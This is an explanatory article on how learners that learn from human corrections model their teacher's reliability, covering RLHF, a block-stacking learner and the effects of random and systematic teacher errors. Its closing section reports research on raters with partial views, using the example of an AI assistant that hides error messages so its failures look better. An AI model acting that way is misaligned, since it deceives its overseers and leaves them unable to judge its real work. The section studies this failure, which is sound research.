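# Teacher reliability in learning from human corrections

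## How machines learn from corrections

For some tasks, such as tidying a kitchen or writing a tactful email, nobody can write down exactly what a machine should do, but a person can still recognise a good result. Engineers therefore often let a person teach the machine by showing it what to do or telling it when it has gone wrong, and the machine infers what the person wants. The machine is called the *learner* and the person the *teacher*, whether she is an engineer, a customer or a paid rater. Robots learn this way from people who push their arms away from their planned path, and developers train the language models behind chatbots on thousands of human judgements.

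Teachers misspeak, look away at the wrong moment and change their minds, and the learner usually has no answer key to check them against. Its designers therefore have to make an assumption about how reliable the teacher is. They usually assume an ideal teacher who is coherent (her remarks bear on what the learner has just done), sincere (she means them), competent (she is right) and timely (she speaks up at once). These assumptions matter because they affect what the machine concludes from feedback.

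### Four kinds of feedback

In a *demonstration*, a person shows the learner how to do the task properly, for example by loading a dishwasher while a household robot records her actions. A *rating* grades something the learner did, as when a passenger gives a driverless taxi ride four stars out of five. In a *comparison*, the teacher sees two behaviours and picks the better one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks a chatbot how to write to a professor about a late assignment. The rater prefers the answer that suggests an apology and a new date to the one that suggests saying he was busy and leaving the professor to deal with it. In a *correction*, the teacher shows or tells the learner that something it did was wrong. For example, when a robot arm carries a mug of coffee over an open laptop, its owner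 pushes the arm to one side or says "not over the laptop".

A bare "no" marks only an error, while a push also supplies a better alternative. Robotics researchers often use the word "correction" only for feedback that includes an alternative. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, define a correction as an improved version of the learner's own imperfect behaviour. In everyday usage, a bare "no" also counts. A robot can give way to a push without learning from it. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) treats a response as learning only if the change lasts. Under shared control, a person can steer the arm for the moment, but the robot will take the old path again next time.

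Metz and colleagues train their learners by fitting a function that scores behaviour, and they treat every kind of feedback except ratings as a comparison. For a comparison, the function has to score the winner above the loser. In a correction, the corrected behaviour beats the learner's original, and in a demonstration, the demonstrated behaviour beats random behaviour. For a rating, the function has to reproduce the grade.

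### Why feedback needs a model of the teacher

A designer must decide how a machine interprets a push on its arm or a press of a button, and the same feedback, given for the same reasons, can produce different learners depending on that decision. *Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers* (Cederborg, 2017) shows this with two buttons, one for approval and one for disapproval. One designer may treat each press as a reward and build a learner that maximizes approvals minus disapprovals. That learner can do well by learning slowly, if its teacher stops pressing once the lesson is over, or by secretly making a mess and winning approval for cleaning it up. Another designer may treat each press as a comment on the action just taken and build a learner that then takes that action more or less often.

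People do not seem to use the buttons as the reward-collecting design requires. In one experiment that Cederborg reviews, the learner moved to a bad spot and then took a series of good steps back to where it had started. Its teachers tended to give more approval than disapproval over the whole loop, so a machine built to collect approvals would have an incentive to repeat the loop forever. The experimenters tried more than one account of what people meant by the buttons, and none captured everything.

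The learner's assumption about how likely the teacher is to give each response in each situation is its *feedback model*. Some designers write it out as a formula. In other systems it sits unstated in the learning rule. Its job is easiest to see in Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence. In words: the learner's belief in a goal after the feedback is proportional to its belief in that goal beforehand, times the probability that the teacher would respond so if that were the goal. In symbols:

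P(goal | feedback) ∝ P(goal) × P(feedback | goal)

The bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing by the total over all candidate goals makes the beliefs add up to 1. The last factor, P(feedback | goal), is the feedback model.

Suppose the learner in the mug example has two candidate goals: carry the mug by the shortest route, or keep coffee away from electronics. The push is evidence for protecting the laptop only because a teacher who cared about the laptop would be more likely to push at that point than one who wanted the shortest route. If the teacher is equally likely to push in either case, perhaps because her sleeve sometimes catches the robot's arm, the push doesn't change the learner's beliefs.

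### The noisily rational teacher

Bayes' rule needs actual probabilities, and most researchers get them from one formula. Let R(A) be the *reward* of behaviour A, a number for how good A is under a given goal. The chance that the teacher prefers A to B is then

exp(bR(A)) / (exp(bR(A)) + exp(bR(B)))

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The parameter b, which papers usually write as β, measures the teacher's reliability. At b = 0 she tosses a coin. As b grows she picks the better option almost every time. Researchers call such a teacher *noisily rational*, or Boltzmann-rational, after a distribution in physics with the same shape.

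Suppose A's reward is 1 higher than B's. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by exp(bR(A)) leaves 1 / (1 + exp(−b)). At b = 1 that is 1 / 1.37, so the teacher picks A 73% of the time. At b = 3 it is 1 / 1.05, or 95%. A larger gap in reward has the same effect as a larger b: at b = 1, a gap of 3 also gives 95%. The noisily rational teacher therefore errs often when two options are nearly equally good and seldom when one is much better.

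The formula has two main justifications. Zeng and colleagues trace one to research on how people tell sensations apart and choose between means of transport. The chooser perceives each option's true reward plus a random error and picks the one that looks better. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the formula follows exactly. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, instead derive it for a person who settles for options that are good enough on average. The formula is the distribution that assumes least about her beyond that, and the lower the average she accepts, the lower her b. Real people need not fit either description, and the formula is widely used in good part because it is convenient. Lindner (2023), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, calls the assumption that teachers are noisily rational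 and unbiased an oversimplification, since feedback varies with the person and the setting and changes as people learn or tire.

This approach is convenient partly because it covers many types of feedback, which Jeon, Milli and Dragan treat as choices of this kind, often from options that nobody lists. A demonstrator chooses among all the ways she could have done the task, and the owner who pushes the arm chooses among all the pushes she could have given. Someone who switches a robot off chooses between stopping it and letting it carry on. A bare "no" is harder to interpret because it names no alternative, and Jeon and colleagues read it as a preference for whatever the teacher had expected the robot to do. They also show why unspoken options matter. The instruction "do not go into the water" is consistent with standing still, but a teacher who wanted the robot to stand still would have said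 so. However, the learner has to guess the list of options, and a wrong guess can lead it to infer the wrong preference.

The value of b also affects which kind of feedback is worth asking for. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) found in simulations that demonstrations tell the learner most when the teacher is highly reliable, and comparisons tell it most when she is not. A careless demonstrator has countless uninformative things she could do, while a comparison gives her only two options. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) assumed a perfectly reliable teacher and found that, with five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed down the possible goals more than corrections or comparisons did. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them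 down most, followed by corrections.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known use of human feedback today is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a system to score well on a learned approximation of people's judgement. In an early version, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people compared one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps for language models. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, which the model learned to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same request. The researchers used these rankings to fit a *reward model*, a function that takes a request and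 an answer and returns a score. Finally, they adjusted the language model by trial and error so that its answers scored highly, with a penalty for straying too far from the version trained by imitation.

RLHF also contains a feedback model, though its users seldom discuss it. Ouyang and colleagues treat the difference between two scores as the log odds that a rater will prefer one answer to the other, which is the noisily rational formula with b = 1. They then look for the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most probable. This is Bayes' rule without the prior beliefs, a common shortcut because the full calculation over every possible reward function is usually infeasible.

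Setting b to 1 is not in itself a strong claim about raters, because only the product of b and the gap in reward enters the formula. Halving b and doubling every score predicts the same choices. Adding a constant to every score also changes nothing, so comparisons can reveal differences in reward but not its absolute level, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The stronger assumptions are that b is the same for every rater and every request, and that errors fade away as the gap widens. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice, which caps the predicted chance of a right answer at 95% and lowers the 73% in the example above to 71%.

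A system that learns from human corrections must allow for some error. Ouyang and colleagues' raters agreed 72.6% of the time. Two raters would agree about that often if each independently picked the better answer about 84% of the time. Raters who made no mistakes but wanted different things could also agree that often, so the agreement rate alone cannot show whether disagreements come from mistakes or from different preferences.

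### The same push, two conclusions

Everything the learner infers depends on its feedback model, and the mug example shows how much. Suppose the learner starts out 80% sure that its owner wants the shortest route and 20% sure that she wants coffee kept away from electronics, and that under each goal the route that suits it is better by 1. Then she pushes the arm away from the laptop. If the learner assumes b = 0, its belief in the laptop goal stays at 20%. If it assumes b = 1, its belief rises to 40%, and it will still take the short route next time. If it assumes b = 3, its belief rises to 83%, and it changes its path at once. When the owner pushes on purpose, the learner with b = 1 makes her push a second time, which raises its belief to 65%. When her sleeve catches the arm by accident, the learner with b = 3 wrongly concludes that she wants coffee kept away from electronics.

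Assuming too much reliability tends to do more damage than assuming too little, and Ghosal and colleagues use algebra to explain why. When the teacher never errs, her true goal remains among the best explanations of her choices whatever b the learner assumes. When she does err, the probability of her choice under the true goal shrinks exponentially as the assumed b rises. The probability of picking the worse of two options that differ by 1 is 27% at b = 1 and 5% at b = 3, but about 1 in 22,000 at b = 10, so a learner that assumes b = 10 nearly rules out her true goal after a single mistake.

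Their simulations on small grid maps supported this. When the simulated teacher was very unreliable, learners that estimated b from a few test questions recovered the goal much better than learners that left b at 1. In a study with seven people, estimating b helped with demonstrations, which the researchers had made hard by giving people slippery controls. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The sample was small, and the method requires teachers to first pursue a goal that the learner already knows, which is seldom practical outside a laboratory.

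A feedback model can also be wrong about what the feedback refers to. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a mistaken model of the person may learn a worse goal than a designer could have written by hand. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) explains that someone who pushes a robot arm with many joints often changes more than she means to, such as lifting a mug while moving it away from a laptop. A robot that treats the whole push as intended also concludes that she likes mugs carried high, and she has to correct that too. On a task where people had to change several things, robots that assumed each push concerned a single aspect of the task learned better and drew fewer wrong inferences, and people spent less effort undoing what the robot had learned by accident.

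## The four assumptions and what each lets the learner conclude

When a teacher corrects a robot by pushing its arm, the learner has to guess what the push was meant to correct. A teacher who speaks can give a reason, but the learner may not know her words, and her sentence may have two meanings. Appelgren and Lascarides (2020), in *Interactive Task Learning via Embodied Corrective Feedback*, built a learner for this situation and, unlike most researchers, stated their assumptions about the teacher. Three of these assumptions concern what she says. The fourth concerns when she says it and does not follow from the other three.

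### Building towers under unknown rules

The learner faces ten coloured blocks on a simulated table and must stack all of them into one, two or three towers. It can put a block on another block, and it can take a block off and return it to the table. It doesn't know that the finished towers must also obey rules about colour. Two of the possible rules sound almost alike:

- The *red rule*: every red block must be on a blue block.
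- The *blue rule*: every blue block must have a red block on it.

Other rules limit the number of blocks of one colour in a tower. The learner sees each block's colour as three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue light, but it starts with no colour words or categories. A simulated teacher watches every move and corrects mistakes with remarks like "no, red blocks should be on blue blocks". The learner has to work out both the rules and what the words mean from these remarks.

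A move counts as a mistake if the learner cannot finish the towers correctly without undoing it. Under the red rule, putting a red block on a yellow one is a *direct violation*. Putting a yellow block on the only free blue block while a red block is still on the table is an *indirect violation*. No block in the tower breaks the red rule, but the red block on the table has no blue block left to go on. The teacher points at the tower after a direct violation and at the stranded block after an indirect one.

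### What one correction reveals

Appelgren and Lascarides state exactly when a remark corrects a move. Let a be the learner's latest action, u the teacher's utterance, M(u) the set of rules that u could express, and G the goal, which contains the rules that really apply. Then

u corrects a ↔ at least one rule in M(u) is in G and a violates it

where ↔ means "if and only if". "Red blocks should be on blue blocks" could express the red rule or the blue rule, so M(u) contains both. A speaker could settle the matter by stressing "blue" or "red", but speech recognisers don't pick up stress reliably, and the researchers left the ambiguity in on purpose. Four situations would make the remark apt:

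| Teacher points at | Rule broken | Block just placed | Block beneath it |
|---|---|---|---|
| the tower | red rule | red | not blue |
| the tower | blue rule | not red | blue |
| a stranded red block | red rule | not red | blue |
| a stranded blue block | blue rule | red | not blue |

For example, a learner that knows no colours yet puts block A on block B. The teacher says "no, red blocks should be on blue blocks" and points at the tower. Either the red rule applies, so A is red and B is not blue, or the blue rule applies, so A is not red and B is blue. The learner cannot tell which, so it asks, "is the block I just placed red?" If she says yes, it learns the red rule, that A's three numbers are an example of red, and that B is not blue. If she says no, it learns the blue rule and its first example of blue. It then takes A off B and plans again.

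A learner that already knows some colours can skip the question. Suppose it is 90% sure that A is red and has no idea whether B is blue. The explanation with the red rule gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the one with the blue rule gets 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The learner starts out 10% sure of each rule, so those probabilities cancel, and the move is 90% likely to have broken the red rule. The learner asks for help only when neither explanation is more than 70% likely, so here it accepts the red rule and concludes that B is probably not blue. It can also use rules to learn colours. Once it is sure that only the red rule applies, it can conclude from the same remark about a maroon block that maroon blocks count as red.

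This condition is a feedback model whose probabilities are all one or zero. The learner gives probability zero to every possibility in which the teacher's remark would be inappropriate. In the example, it has six yes-or-no questions to answer: whether each of the two rules applies, whether the move broke each of them, whether A is red and whether B is blue. That makes 64 combinations, and one correction leaves 4. The learner never reconsiders the other 60 while it works on that set of blocks, so a single false correction can rule out the true combination. This learner is an extreme case of the overconfident learner from the previous section, whose assumed b is too high.

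### From what she says to what is true

Such confidence makes sense only if the teacher is ideal. Appelgren and Lascarides call her coherent if "a specific coherence relation connects her utterance to its context", sincere if "she believes what she says" and competent if "what she believes is true". A *coherence relation* is the kind of link that lets a listener make sense of a remark, such as explaining, elaborating on or correcting what came before. With these definitions the learner can reason as follows:

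1. The teacher said that red blocks should be on blue blocks.
2. She is sincere, so she believes it.
3. She is competent, so it is true, and the red rule or the blue rule applies.
4. She is coherent, so the rule explains what was wrong with the latest move.

Without the last step, the learner would hear a rule but learn nothing about A and B. A coherent teacher would not mention a rule about red and blue blocks after the learner put a yellow block on a green one, because the rule cannot explain that mistake. The learner also relies on coherence to interpret individual words. In the instruction "put a red block on a blue block", the colour words describe blocks that are on the table. In the correction "no, that should be a blue block", the word "blue" describes what is missing, so the learner should conclude that the block it used is not blue. If it took the correction for a description, it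 would associate "blue" with a block of another colour.

The relevant context can also reach further back than the latest move. "That is wrong for the same reason" makes sense only after an earlier correction, so the learner links it to the most recent correction that fits and concludes that both moves broke the same rule. This helped most when the red rule and the blue rule both applied, because the learner initially considers each rule unlikely and tends to settle for one. The average number of mistakes fell from 17.7 to 11.8.

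The learner made far fewer mistakes when it used the teacher's reasons. The researchers tested it on 50 sets of rules, with 50 sets of blocks for each, and counted how often the teacher had to correct it. With two rules of the red or blue kind, it averaged about 26 mistakes. A version that ignored the teacher's words and used only the "no" and the pointing made 100, and a version that forgot everything between sets of blocks made about 242. The teacher was simulated and all its remarks were true, so these figures show what a learner can gain from reasons when it is right to trust them.

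### What silence adds

A learner can also learn from moves that draw no comment. Suppose it is confident that the blue rule applies, puts an unfamiliar block on a blue one, and hears nothing. It concludes that the unfamiliar block is red. If it puts a red block on a yellow one and hears nothing, it concludes that the red rule does not apply. The reasoning behind both conclusions is short:

1. The teacher did not correct the move.
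2. So she noticed no error.
3. So there was no error.

Step 2 requires that the teacher speak up whenever she notices an error, and step 3 requires that she notice every error. Neither premise follows from the definitions of coherent, sincere and competent, which only constrain what a teacher says and believes. A teacher who never speaks says nothing insincere or irrelevant. If she spends the session looking at her phone, she may have no beliefs about the towers, and so no false ones.

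"Competent" could be stretched to mean that the teacher knows everything relevant, including whether each move was right. She would then notice every error, but she might still let a small one pass out of politeness, or wait to see whether the learner finds it alone. Appelgren and Lascarides stipulate both that she notices every error and that she corrects it. In their set-up, the teacher and the learner share an understanding of her *dialogue strategy*: if the learner makes a move that it will have to undo, she corrects it. They introduce her good timing with the phrase "in other words", as if it restated the three definitions, but it is a separate assumption that their learner also needs.

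The correction condition makes this easy to miss because "if and only if" joins two claims. The first is that the teacher corrects a move only if it broke a rule she could be expressing. Sincerity, competence and coherence support this claim, and the learner relies on it when the teacher makes a correction. The second is that the teacher corrects every move that broke such a rule. The learner relies on this when the teacher is silent, and it requires the teacher to be timely.

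Silence added much less than reasons did. With two rules, learning from silence cut the average number of mistakes from 23.6 to 22.3, and with three rules from 38.3 to 35.5. The largest gain, from 17.7 to 12.8, came when the red rule and the blue rule both applied. These averages may understate how much the learner could gain from silence, since it used silence only when it was more than 70% sure of the colour of a block in the move. Using it after every move made the calculations too large to finish.

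Appelgren and Lascarides (2023), in *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections*, avoided the problem by having the teacher say "yes" after a correct action. The simulated learner had to act on coloured shapes in the right manner, standing in for a robot that must wipe up almonds gently and marker pen firmly. The learner can reason from a "yes" as it does from a correction: the teacher said the action was right, so she believes it, and so it is true. If she has looked away, she says nothing and the learner concludes nothing. A learner that ignored "yes" made an average of 7 mistakes in 100 situations instead of 5, though the researchers ran only five trials. The drawback is that the teacher has to comment on every action.

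### Four imperfect teachers

A teacher can violate one of the four assumptions and satisfy the others, and the learner's false conclusions depend on which one the teacher violates.

Competence covers both what the teacher knows about the task and what she sees the learner do. A sincere teacher can be mistaken about either. Suppose she knows that red blocks should be on blue blocks, but mistakes a purple block for a red one in poor light. When the learner puts it on a yellow block, she says "no, red blocks should be on blue blocks". Her statement of the rule is true and sincere, but her "no" wrongly implies that the move broke it. If the learner already knows the rule, it concludes that purple blocks are red. If she instead sees colours perfectly but has forgotten that the rule requires red blocks to be on green ones, she may correct a red block on a green one. The learner can then get the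 colours right and the rule wrong.

A teacher who lies can still say something true. She might want the towers to fail and, believing that no colour rules apply, invent the red rule, which turns out to be real. She is neither sincere nor competent, and her lie is true only because she is wrong about the rules. The learner ends up with a true belief, but if it checked only whether her remarks were true, it would trust the next one too.

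A teacher who is right but late can mislead the learner in a different way. Suppose the learner puts a red block on a yellow one, then starts a second tower by putting a green block on a purple one. The teacher then says "no, red blocks should be on blue blocks", referring to the first move. She is sincere and competent, and her remark is coherent because it bears on an earlier part of the context. But the learner assumes that she is timely, so it applies the correction to the second move. If it doesn't know the colours yet, it concludes either that the green block is red or that the purple block is blue. It then undoes the correct move and leaves the mistake in place. It may also have learned something false from her silence after the first move.

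An expert may see at a glance that a tower is wrong but be unable to put the rule into words, so she says only "no". Her "no" is sincere, true, timely and about the latest move, so all four assumptions hold. The learner can still conclude only that the move broke some rule, which leaves it close to the version that ignored words and made 100 mistakes instead of 26. If she feels obliged to give a reason and picks the wrong one, a learner that could tell her correct verdict from her false explanation would keep only the "no".

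### Competence and honesty in human communication

People face the same problem when they listen to each other. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation, which they call epistemic vigilance. They separate vigilance about a speaker's competence from vigilance about her honesty, and they think honesty is the bigger problem. Other people are wrong about as often as we are, and they know things we don't, so we could benefit from relying on their competence even blindly. But their interests seldom match ours exactly, and sometimes they gain by deceiving us.

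Sperber and colleagues also distinguish understanding a message from accepting it. A listener can know what a salesman means without believing him. The tower learner cannot separate the two, because Appelgren and Lascarides treat what the teacher's remark implies, what she meant and what is true as the same thing. The learner uses the truth of her remark to work out its meaning. In the example with blocks A and B, it chose between the red rule and the blue rule by checking which could be both true and broken. If it allowed that she might be wrong, it could no longer rule out other explanations, including one in which A is red, B is blue and she made a mistake.

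Some psychologists have argued that people start out like the tower learner, by believing what they hear. In an experiment that Sperber and colleagues review, participants read statements about the meaning of words in Hopi, a Native American language, such as "A Monishna is a star". A signal then marked each one as true or false. When experimenters distracted participants during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true. But learning that a Monishna is not a star had no consequences for them. When other researchers used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the effect disappeared. So people seem to check more carefully when a falsehood would have consequences, and the Hopi result is weak evidence that people believe what they hear by default.

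Sperber and colleagues also object to the idea that people trust by default and become critical only when something seems wrong, because noticing a problem requires already paying some attention. They compare this to walking through a crowd, where people trust strangers not to bump into them because everyone keeps some watch on everyone else. The tower learner does not monitor its teacher in this way. Its model does not allow for teacher mistakes, so it explains a false correction by changing its beliefs about colours or rules. If the teacher's corrections contradicted each other, it could be left with no explanation for them.

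A vigilant learner would need to estimate how far to trust its source while learning from her. In *Epistemic trust*, Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012) built a computational model of how children might do this. The learner in their model reasons separately about how knowledgeable and how helpful an informant is, while also learning about the world.

One measure of a teacher's reliability is not enough, because her knowledge determines how much the learner could learn from her answers, and her intentions determine how it should interpret them. Suppose a learner asks whether a block is red or blue, and it must be one of the two. A teacher who knows and wants to help is right every time. A teacher who doesn't know is right half the time, whatever her intentions. A teacher who knows and wants to deceive is wrong every time, so a learner that knew she was deceiving it could reverse her answers.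 The noisily rational model from the previous section cannot represent this last teacher, because for any b of zero or more, a noisily rational teacher picks the better option at least half the time.

### Why start with an ideal teacher

The idealisation is reasonable because teaching is one of the situations where deception is least likely. Sperber and colleagues name teaching one's own children and coordinating joint action as cases where a speaker gains nothing by misleading her audience. Someone teaching her own household robot is in much the same position. The assumption is less safe for a paid rater who gains by finishing quickly.

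The tower learner also has nothing to check its teacher against. It learns what "red" means from her corrections, so until it has learned some words it cannot tell a false remark about red blocks from a true one, and it has to start by trusting some of what she says. Assuming an infallible teacher lets researchers study one difficulty at a time. Unknown words and ambiguous sentences are already difficult, and if the teacher is never wrong, every mistake the learner makes comes from its own reasoning.

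Appelgren and Lascarides say their learner needs more work before real people can teach it. One limitation they name is the assumption that the teacher never makes mistakes. Another is how the learner interprets silence, since a person may be inattentive or slow. Their simulation avoids this second problem by giving the teacher time to react to each move. They proposed softening the model's probabilities, and in 2021 they gave the learner a simulated teacher who makes mistakes.

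Most of the later work by this group at the University of Edinburgh still assumes a truthful teacher but makes her messages harder to interpret. In the 2023 study, the teacher sometimes gave only part of a rule. If the learner acts slowly on a red square and hears "no, do it quickly", the rule might concern red things, squares, or only red squares, and the learner has to consider all three until later feedback distinguishes them. Even a full correction such as "no, wipe almonds gently and slowly" leaves open what went wrong. Appelgren and Lascarides list three possibilities: the learner didn't recognise the almonds, it didn't know the rule, or it wrongly thought it was being gentle. The learner averaged 11 mistakes in 100 situations when the teacher stated half the rules only in part, and 5 when she always stated them in full.

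Rubavičius (2025), in *Processing Embodied Conversation for Interactive Task Learning*, likewise assumes a teacher whose messages are always accurate and relevant. Rubavicius, Fagan and colleagues (2025), in *SECURE*, ran a similar learner on a real robot arm and asked it to put two Granny Smith apples in a basket, although it didn't know what a Granny Smith was. When it picked up the wrong apple, the teacher said "No. This is a golden delicious". The robot concluded that the apple was a Golden Delicious, because she said so, and that it was not a Granny Smith, because otherwise she would have had no reason to object. Both conclusions depend on her honesty, and the researchers acknowledge that people often deceive robots in the real world.

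## Mistaken teachers, with random and with systematic errors

The block-stacking learner took every correction as true, but even sincere people who know a task well make mistakes. How much harm the mistakes do depends largely on whether they form a pattern. A *random error* is unrelated to the teacher's other errors, such as accidentally pressing the wrong button one time in twenty. A *systematic error* recurs in the same direction in the same kind of case. For example, someone who judges a kitchen robot only by how clean the worktops look will praise it every time it hides dirty pans in a cupboard. As feedback accumulates, random errors tend to cancel out, while systematic errors make the learner more confident in something false.

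### Counting approvals

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduced Advise, a learner that allows for random errors by the teacher. Advise treats each approval or disapproval as a label on the action just taken rather than as a reward. It needs one number about the teacher, the probability C that any one of her labels is correct.

Suppose she has approved an action a times and disapproved of it r times. If the action is right, the probability of that record is C^a × (1 − C)^r. If it is wrong, the probability is (1 − C)^a × C^r. When the learner starts with no opinion, Bayes' rule divides the probability for "right" by the sum of the two. The common factors cancel, and only the surplus of approvals over disapprovals matters. With d = a − r,

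P(the action is right) = C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

Ten approvals and eight disapprovals therefore count for exactly as much as two approvals alone.

A learner that assumes C = 0.95 gives an action a 99.7% probability of being correct once d reaches 2. If the teacher is actually right only 60% of the time, that probability should be 69%, so the learner would be wrong about nearly a third of these actions.

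However, a mistaken C distorts only the learner's confidence. For any C above 0.5, the learner favours an action when approvals outnumber disapprovals and rejects it when disapprovals outnumber approvals, so an overconfident learner can recover if it keeps receiving feedback. After 100 labels from a teacher who is right 60% of the time, the majority is wrong less than 2% of the time. Griffith and colleagues report that Advise worked well with infrequent and inconsistent feedback.

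A less accurate teacher has to give many more labels. The table shows the surplus that makes a learner 99% sure if it knows her accuracy, and roughly how many labels she has to give to reach that surplus.

| Teacher's accuracy | Surplus needed | Labels needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2 | about 2 |
| 80% | 4 | about 7 |
| 60% | 12 | about 60 |
| 51% | 115 | more than 5,000 |

### The 50% threshold

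When C = 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 for any d. A teacher who is right half the time is as likely to approve a wrong action as a right one, so her labels are not evidence for either, however many she gives. When C is below 0.5, the labels are informative again, but only for a learner that reverses them, as it could with a teacher known to deceive.

Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020), in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, tested this in two simulated tasks, sorting eight objects and finding a way through a maze. A simulated teacher labelled every action as correct or wrong, and the researchers made a fixed share of the labels false. Their learner raises its preference for an action by a fixed amount after an approval and lowers it by the same amount after a disapproval, so it too keeps a running count of approvals minus disapprovals. The researchers ran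 1,000 training sessions for each condition, and the table shows how many steps it took until the learner had mastered the task in 99% of them.

| False labels | Sorting | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| none | 503 | 393 |
| 10% | 892 | 871 |
| 30% | 4,065 | 5,681 |
| 50% | never | never |

Learning slows because false labels cancel true ones. With 30% false labels, each label moves the count in the right direction by an average of only 0.4 instead of 1. That alone would make learning take two and a half times as long, but the sorting robot took eight times as long and the maze robot fourteen. This is partly because the figures describe the slowest sessions, where errors happened to cluster. The researchers tested no error rates between 30% and 50%, so their results don't show how close to 50% the error rate can get before learning becomes too slow to be useful.

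In another version, the teacher also pointed to the action she wanted, using gestures whose meaning the learner had to work out. This made learning much faster, and with 30% false labels the maze robot needed only 135 steps. But when half the labels were false, 997 of the 1,000 maze sessions failed, although every gesture was correct. The learner used the labels to work out what the gestures meant, so it couldn't interpret the gestures when the labels were uninformative.

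The 50% threshold applies only to feedback with two possible values. When Najar and colleagues kept the labels correct and made half of the gestures wrong, every session still succeeded, though more slowly than if the robot had ignored the gestures. The robot used the gesture it had seen most often in each situation, and a teacher who picks the right one of several gestures half the time still picks it more often than any other.

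The 50% figure also assumes that the teacher condemns right actions as often as she approves wrong ones. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, dropped that assumption. They trained a program that operates a computer by clicking and typing, and an AI model, as the teacher, judged from the final screenshot whether the program had completed the task. Its judgments are informative as long as the share of successes it rejects and the share of failures it accepts add up to less than 100%. When they add up to exactly 100%, the teacher accepts successes and failures at the same rate. A teacher that accepts 80% of failures but never rejects a success is still somewhat useful, because its rejections are always right.

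Sumyk and Kosovan also corrected for the errors. They score an acceptance as 1 and a rejection as 0, subtract the share of failures that the judge accepts, and divide by 1 minus the sum of the judge's two error rates. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of failures and rejects 10% of successes. An acceptance then counts as 0.8 / 0.7, or 1.14, and a rejection as −0.2 / 0.7, or −0.29. Over many verdicts, the corrected scores average 1 for successes and 0 for failures. Training on corrected verdicts raised the program's success rate by an average of 12.6 percentage points on three sets of test tasks, 5.1 points more than training on the raw verdicts.

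The researchers had to estimate the two error rates on separate tasks with known answers. The correction also assumes that the judge is equally likely to accept any failure. If the judge always accepts one kind of failure, the program still earns 1.14 each time it fails that way.

### Errors that recur

Two teachers can each be right 95% of the time across 100 situations but make different kinds of errors. One makes a random error in 5% of her labels, while the other is always right in 95 situations and always wrong in the remaining five. If each labels an action three times in every situation and the learner goes by the majority, the learner will be wrong about one situation or none with the first teacher and about five with the second. More labels from the second teacher won't correct those five.

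Assuming a less reliable teacher doesn't solve the problem either. A learner that sets C at 0.6 still becomes 99% sure of a wrong action after 12 mistaken approvals in a row, because the formula for C treats errors as independent, so 12 repetitions of one misunderstanding count as 12 pieces of evidence.

Another remedy for random error is to ask more people. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) group users with similar preferences and fit one reward model to each group, so that one person's mistakes matter less. In simulations with sparse and noisy labels, this worked better than fitting a model to each user. But pooling doesn't correct mistakes that users share. A method that groups people by their answers could put everyone with the same misconception into one group and treat the misconception as a preference.

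A sincere teacher can be systematically wrong about what the learner did, what it can do, or how the world works. In each case she may still want the right thing. The learner goes wrong because it mistakes the effects of her false belief for a preference.

### When the teacher sees only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study RLHF with raters who cannot see everything the learner does. In their main example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the user by redirecting them. The rater compares two attempts by looking at the output. Lang and colleagues assume she is noisily rational but judges each attempt by what she believes happened. She scores an attempt by averaging the values of all the behaviors that could have produced the output she saw, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

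For example, suppose an untouched computer is worth 0 to her and a failed installation −5 (the numbers are invented). If she sees an error message, she knows that the installation failed and scores it −5. If she sees no message, she thinks it 80% likely that the assistant did nothing and 20% likely that it failed and hid the message, so her score is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−5) = −1. She therefore prefers the hidden failure to the visible one, although they are equally bad, and at b = 1 she picks it 98% of the time. A learner that assumes she saw everything concludes that hiding the message is worth 4 points.

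More feedback only confirms this. Lang and colleagues show that with unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF recovers the rater's impressions exactly, so the trained system maximises how good its behaviour looks to her. They define two ways in which this can go wrong, always by comparison with some reference behaviour:

- *Deceptive inflating*: the rater overestimates the learner by more, on average, than she overestimates the reference, and her impression of it is at least as good.
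- *Overjustification*: the rater underestimates the learner by less, on average, than she underestimates the reference, but its true performance is worse.

The assistant that hides its errors shows deceptive inflating when compared with one that fails openly. The teacher overestimates it by 4 points, and her impression rises from −5 to −1. For overjustification, suppose that a quiet installation is worth 6, but she scores it 3 because she is unsure whether anything happened. An installation with pages of progress messages is worth 5 because it wastes her time, and she scores it 5 because the messages leave no doubt. She prefers the wordy installation, so the learner gives up a point of real value to make a better impression.

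Neither definition requires intent. An assistant can show deceptive inflating without representing the rater or her beliefs, because training reinforced whatever she preferred. Lang and colleagues also prove that if the same events always look the same to the rater, a system that maximises how good its behaviour looks to her, but behaves less well than it could, must show at least one of the two failures.

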